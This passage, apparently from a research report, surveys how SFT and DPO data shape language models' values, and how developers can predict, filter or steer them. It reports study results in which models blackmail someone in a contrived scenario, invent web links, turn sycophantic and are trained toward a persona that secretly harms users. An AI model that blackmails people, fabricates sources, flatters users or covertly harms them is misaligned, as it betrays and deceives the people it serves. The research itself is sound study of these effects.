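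The Think model went through the same sequence of stages but didn't acquire the preference for harmless options. Its DPO pairs compared a strong reasoner with a weak one on reasoning tasks, while the Instruct model's pairs compared replies in conversations. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* concludes that the preference probably comes from comparing examples of how an assistant should behave, not from DPO itself. The two models also differ in their SFT data and in whether they write out their reasoning, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Training the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint on the Think model's preference pairs would test the explanation directly.

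## Can developers predict or steer values by choosing the data?

Olmo 3 became less cautious during DPO because of its preference pairs, so its developers could in principle have found the problem in the data before training. Sun and colleagues tested how well they could predict such changes from a dataset without training a model on it.

### Predicting which values will rise

Their method uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and then averaged the differences over all $N$ pairs:

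$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $x_i$ for the prompt, and $y_{w,i}$ and $y_{l,i}$ for the chosen and rejected responses. Each value $v$ has a direction $u_v$, which they calculated from the sample answers in their value test. The dot product $\bar d \cdot u_v$ measures how strongly the average pair points towards that value.

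In an invented example with only two activations, the average difference might be (0.3, −0.1). If the direction for "luxury" is (0.8, 0.2), its score is 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22. If the direction for "trauma responsiveness" is (−0.6, 0.4), its score is −0.18 − 0.04 = −0.22. The method predicts that luxury will rise relative to trauma responsiveness. It doesn't predict an absolute rise, because a direction can include something that nearly every dataset would increase, so the researchers used only the order of the scores.

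For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741. This result is weaker than it seems because most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often, and Sun and colleagues think their method probably just detected this. If one tendency moves most of the 265 values together, a method can achieve a high correlation just by getting the direction of that tendency right. On some other datasets, however, the predictions were better than a ranking based on refusal alone, even when that ranking used the actual direction of the change in refusals.

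SFT data have no rejected responses, so the researchers compared each example answer with the one the model would have written itself. This worked less well. For SFT, simple text embeddings predicted better than activations did, and the method failed on both of Olmo's own SFT stages. One possible reason is that SFT changes a model so much that its earlier answers are no longer a useful baseline. But embeddings describe only the text, not how a particular model processes it. When a model trained on faulty code lost some of its safety-related values, embeddings did not predict the loss, while activations did so moderately well.

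The predictions barely changed when the researchers used only 1 per cent of a dataset, which for Olmo's DPO data would be about 2,600 pairs. The signal was apparently spread throughout the data rather than concentrated in a few unusual examples.

They also split datasets in half by the direction each example pointed. SFT on the "safer" half of WildChat made Olmo more cautious than SFT on all of WildChat. DPO on the "less safe" half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs made it less cautious than DPO on all of them. In both cases, the omitted half had been weakening the change. But training on only that half produced smaller changes that were harder to predict, so a dataset's average direction doesn't fully determine its effect.

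In another experiment, the researchers trained Olmo's SFT model on about 16,000 of its DPO pairs, then trained a second copy on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The differences between responses were equally large in both runs, but the swapped pairs, which rewarded caution, changed the model's values more. Strengthening the caution that SFT had taught was easier than reversing it.

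### Finding out what a dataset rewards, and where

A ranking of 265 values doesn't show a developer which conversations are responsible. Bhalla and colleagues designed a more detailed check. They sorted Olmo's preference pairs into groups with similar content, ignoring which response was the chosen one. For each group $B$ and each kind of behaviour $m$, such as refusing, they then calculated

$$\Delta_{B,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

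where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the behaviour's features appear more in the chosen response of pair $i$, and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Suppose that among pairs about dangerous requests, only the chosen response refuses in 10 per cent of cases and only the rejected one does in 40 per cent. The average is −0.30. If the average elsewhere is −0.05, $\Delta$ is −0.25, so the data discourage refusal more in that group than in general. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because chosen responses are often longer and may contain more of almost everything.

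After training a Llama model with DPO on the data, the researchers compared its answers with those of the SFT model. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much each behaviour changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method grouped the data by prompt and predicted what the model would learn to do in each kind of conversation. Its predictions accounted for 58 per cent of the variation, partly because many groups each made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

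The second version revealed problems that an overall average would hide. After DPO, the model was better at identifying which benchmark a test question came from, and it gave users more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented.

The 90 per cent figure doesn't mean developers can predict 90 per cent of a change in values. Many of the behaviours concerned formatting or standard refusal phrases, and the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs. Predicting how the model would discuss a subject missing from the data would probably be harder.

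### Why deleting examples often fails

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that deleting the SFT examples identified as teaching an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it. The team studied Gemini's three hereditary traits. To measure negative emotion, it repeatedly told a model that it was wrong and rated the emotion in the model's replies from 0 to 10. For date confusion, it used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted the date. For blackmail, it counted how often the model blackmailed someone in a contrived scenario.

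The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four versions of the dataset. One kept Olmo's original answers, and the others replaced them with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini had written the answers but not when the other models had. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model had written the answers.

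Next, the team looked for the prompts responsible. Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date in 734 cases and involved role-play in 540. Using Gemini's answers for only the date prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced date confusion, while doing the reverse prevented it. The role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team deleted these prompts from the Gemini version, the traits remained almost as strong as before.

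Deleting an answer from the training data has a different effect from replacing it. If the developer replaces a sceptical summary of a document from 2026 with a plain one, the model has an example of accepting the date. If the developer only deletes the sceptical summaries, the model has no such example and may behave in whatever way best fits the rest of Gemini's answers. The same may hold for political stances, where deleting every answer that opposes immigration would not necessarily make a model neutral on the subject, but adding balanced answers might. None of these studies tested this.

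The team considered seven explanations for the failure of filters:

| Why a trait might survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning from unrelated text | Unlikely, because the model that wrote the answers and the model trained on them started from different weights |
| SFT activates a "Gemini" persona learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
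| The model infers a persona from the remaining answers | Mild support, because date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers |
| The data don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whatever the answers | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, which depended on who wrote the answers |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, for the same reason |

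Blackmail transferred more easily than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts increased blackmail. All 89 came from a safety dataset and involved a refusal. The blackmail results are harder to interpret, though, because a model has to notice the opportunity before it can blackmail anyone. Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often after training on Olmo's answers. Even when it noticed, it was less likely to blackmail than after training on the other models' answers.

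Filtering preference data can fail too. Bhalla and colleagues found preference pairs that taught a model to write fan fiction with questionable content and removed them with a text search, but DPO on the remaining pairs still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in Olmo's SFT data and suggest that other DPO pairs, perhaps those containing ordinary fan fiction, strengthened what SFT had already taught.

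### Preference pairs aimed at a value

Developers can deliberately add a trait with little data. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5 per cent of Olmo's SFT prompts so that they mentioned goblins. For 5 per cent of the DPO prompts, they made new preference pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to a set of benchmark questions. They changed both stages because they considered it almost impossible for DPO to teach a behaviour, without damaging the model in other ways, if the SFT model hardly ever shows it.

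In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPO alone can teach a value when the preference pairs consistently reward it. They combined four existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had a Mistral model list the values in every response. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it, swapping the chosen and rejected responses where needed so that the one expressing the value was always preferred. The datasets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

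They used these pairs to train eight models at different stages of post-training, then had the models write about 212 political issues. The table shows the share of answers that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values and the models in each group. "Prompt" means a system prompt instructed the model to express the value.

| Starting model | No change | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
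|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3 models) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| After SFT (2 models) | 2.9% | 29.7% | 4.1% | 34.6% |
| Fully post-trained (3 models) | 2.8% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 42.2% |

DPO increased the target value about fivefold in base models but added only 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points in the others. This is consistent with SFT making a model's values harder to change. But part of the difference may come from base models learning to behave like assistants, since they ignored the system prompt before DPO and partly followed it afterwards.

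The small effect on post-trained models also depends on the settings. These results used the common value of 0.1 for $\beta$, which ties the model to its starting point. With DPO and the system prompt combined, reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 raised the share of answers expressing fairness from 47 to 82 per cent, and creativity from 22 to 51 per cent. Values with more training pairs did not always appear in more answers. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, justice appeared in 50 per cent of answers after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14 per cent after 15,758. However, justice is also a more natural theme than curiosity in an essay about a political issue.

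The labels contained errors. Human annotators confirmed the target value in about 77 per cent of the chosen responses they checked, but in only 38 per cent when that value was empathy, perhaps because people expect any chatbot to be empathetic. The same Mistral model labelled both the training pairs and the results, so it could have repeated its labelling errors and counted them as successes.

### What else changes

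Training a model for one value also changed others. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Arora and colleagues then tested the models on 500 harmful requests. Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy increased refusals, while training for violence or deception reduced them. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did, although creativity has no obvious connection to complying with harmful requests. Models also became more validating towards users, whichever of the 15 values they were trained for.

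Some of these side effects may come from the system prompt rather than DPO. The researchers compared unchanged models with models that had both DPO training and the system prompt. In post-trained models, the prompt had by far the larger effect on the target value. A model told to be creative might comply more readily without any new training. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

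In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how closely other values change along with the one being targeted. Before and after an intervention, they had models judge actions in everyday scenarios on a five-point scale, and converted the judgements into scores from −1 to 1 on ten basic human values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then calculated how strongly the changes in each pair of values correlated across scenarios. The "tax" combines these correlations into one number, which is high when a change in one value tends to come with changes in others, whether or not those changes are desirable.

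The reported tax was usually between 0.10 and 0.15. The published formula can produce numbers this low only if the calculation leaves out each value's correlation with itself. In that case, a tax of 0.12 means that the typical correlation between two values was about 0.04, so most values moved nearly independently, although particular pairs may have been more closely linked.

Chen and Shen's most useful result on which training stage has more influence compares SFT with DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. They tried to make the model value power less, using the same learning rate for both methods. At the best of six checkpoints, DPO had moved the score by 0.125 in the intended direction and SFT by 0.029. By the last checkpoint, DPO's shift was 0.109 with a tax of 0.158, while SFT had moved the score slightly in the wrong direction, with a tax of 0.128.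 Chen and Shen write that SFT attains the higher gain, but in these figures DPO's gain is higher. Putting eight examples in the prompt, without any further training, moved the score by 0.09 in the intended direction.

This result covers one value in one small model, so DPO's advantage might not hold elsewhere. But it is a counterexample to any general rule that SFT changes values more than preference optimization does. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SFT started from a finished assistant, not a base model.

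### Training a whole character

A developer can also create pairs with a large value gap from scratch, as Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues did in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. The personas included a loving assistant, one devoted to human flourishing and one that secretly tries to harm users. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses by following the constitution. The model in training wrote the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without it.

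This design uses the model's own response as the rejected one, so each pair directly contrasts the desired behaviour with the model's current behaviour. This avoids the problem Sun and colleagues had with HH-RLHF, whose chosen responses were less safe than the model's own.

After DPO, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then trained it on these texts with SFT. To measure the effect, they told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A judge model inferred the chosen trait from the answer. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits.

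They applied the method to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so models from three companies came to prefer similar traits. The new characters also held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by a system prompt alone. The researchers found no loss on common benchmarks.

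Later training can therefore substantially change how a finished assistant behaves, at least in models of this size. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from preference optimization, because the method ended with SFT and its DPO stage also included a small SFT term. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the chosen responses and judged the results, so it may have been especially good at recognising its own way of expressing the traits.

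### Choosing between the data and the algorithm

SFT data are probably the best place to start for a developer who wants balanced answers on immigration. In Google DeepMind's experiment, changing the answers for 5 to 7 per cent of the prompts was enough to add or remove a trait. The main drawback is that the developer needs new answers, since deleting the old ones may achieve little. A model that already has the desired behaviour can write them, but training on its answers may also pass on its other habits.

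Timing also matters, because a separate round of SFT late in training can weaken some of a model's abilities. When Ettinger and colleagues tried further SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data for Olmo 3 Think, the model got worse on every benchmark they used. DPO on the same preference data improved it. It may therefore be safer to include the new answers in the original SFT data.

Skipping preference optimization to protect the values that SFT taught also has a drawback. When Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on Olmo's SFT and DPO models, the SFT model never overtook the DPO model on any test. A developer who keeps this stage should check whether the pairs reward taking a side on immigration and, if they do, can add pairs that reward balance. Selecting pairs from existing datasets is easy, but it had little effect on post-trained models at the usual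 settings. Writing new pairs, as Maiya and colleagues did, requires a capable model to produce thousands of responses. Either way, the developer would have to test for changes in other values, especially in how readily the model refuses requests.

Changing the algorithm is mainly useful if the data already contain the right signal. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO learned a stance from opposing pairs much more readily than PPO did at its standard settings. Within DPO, a lower $\beta$ strengthens the effect of the pairs. A more targeted option is reward shaping, which subtracts a score for an unwanted behaviour from the reward:

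$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ encourages the behaviour instead. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to restore some of the caution that DPO had removed. Across four models, it was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and the models kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. Filtering the data could only stop a model from learning to comply, while a larger weight on the shaping term could make it more cautious than it had been after SFT.

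When the researchers used shaping to make a model more playful, its benchmark performance fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the shaping. Shaping also failed to reduce the general sycophancy left over from SFT. Increasing the penalty brought sycophancy back down to about its level after SFT, but beyond a certain point, further increases kept lowering the model's accuracy without reducing sycophancy any more.
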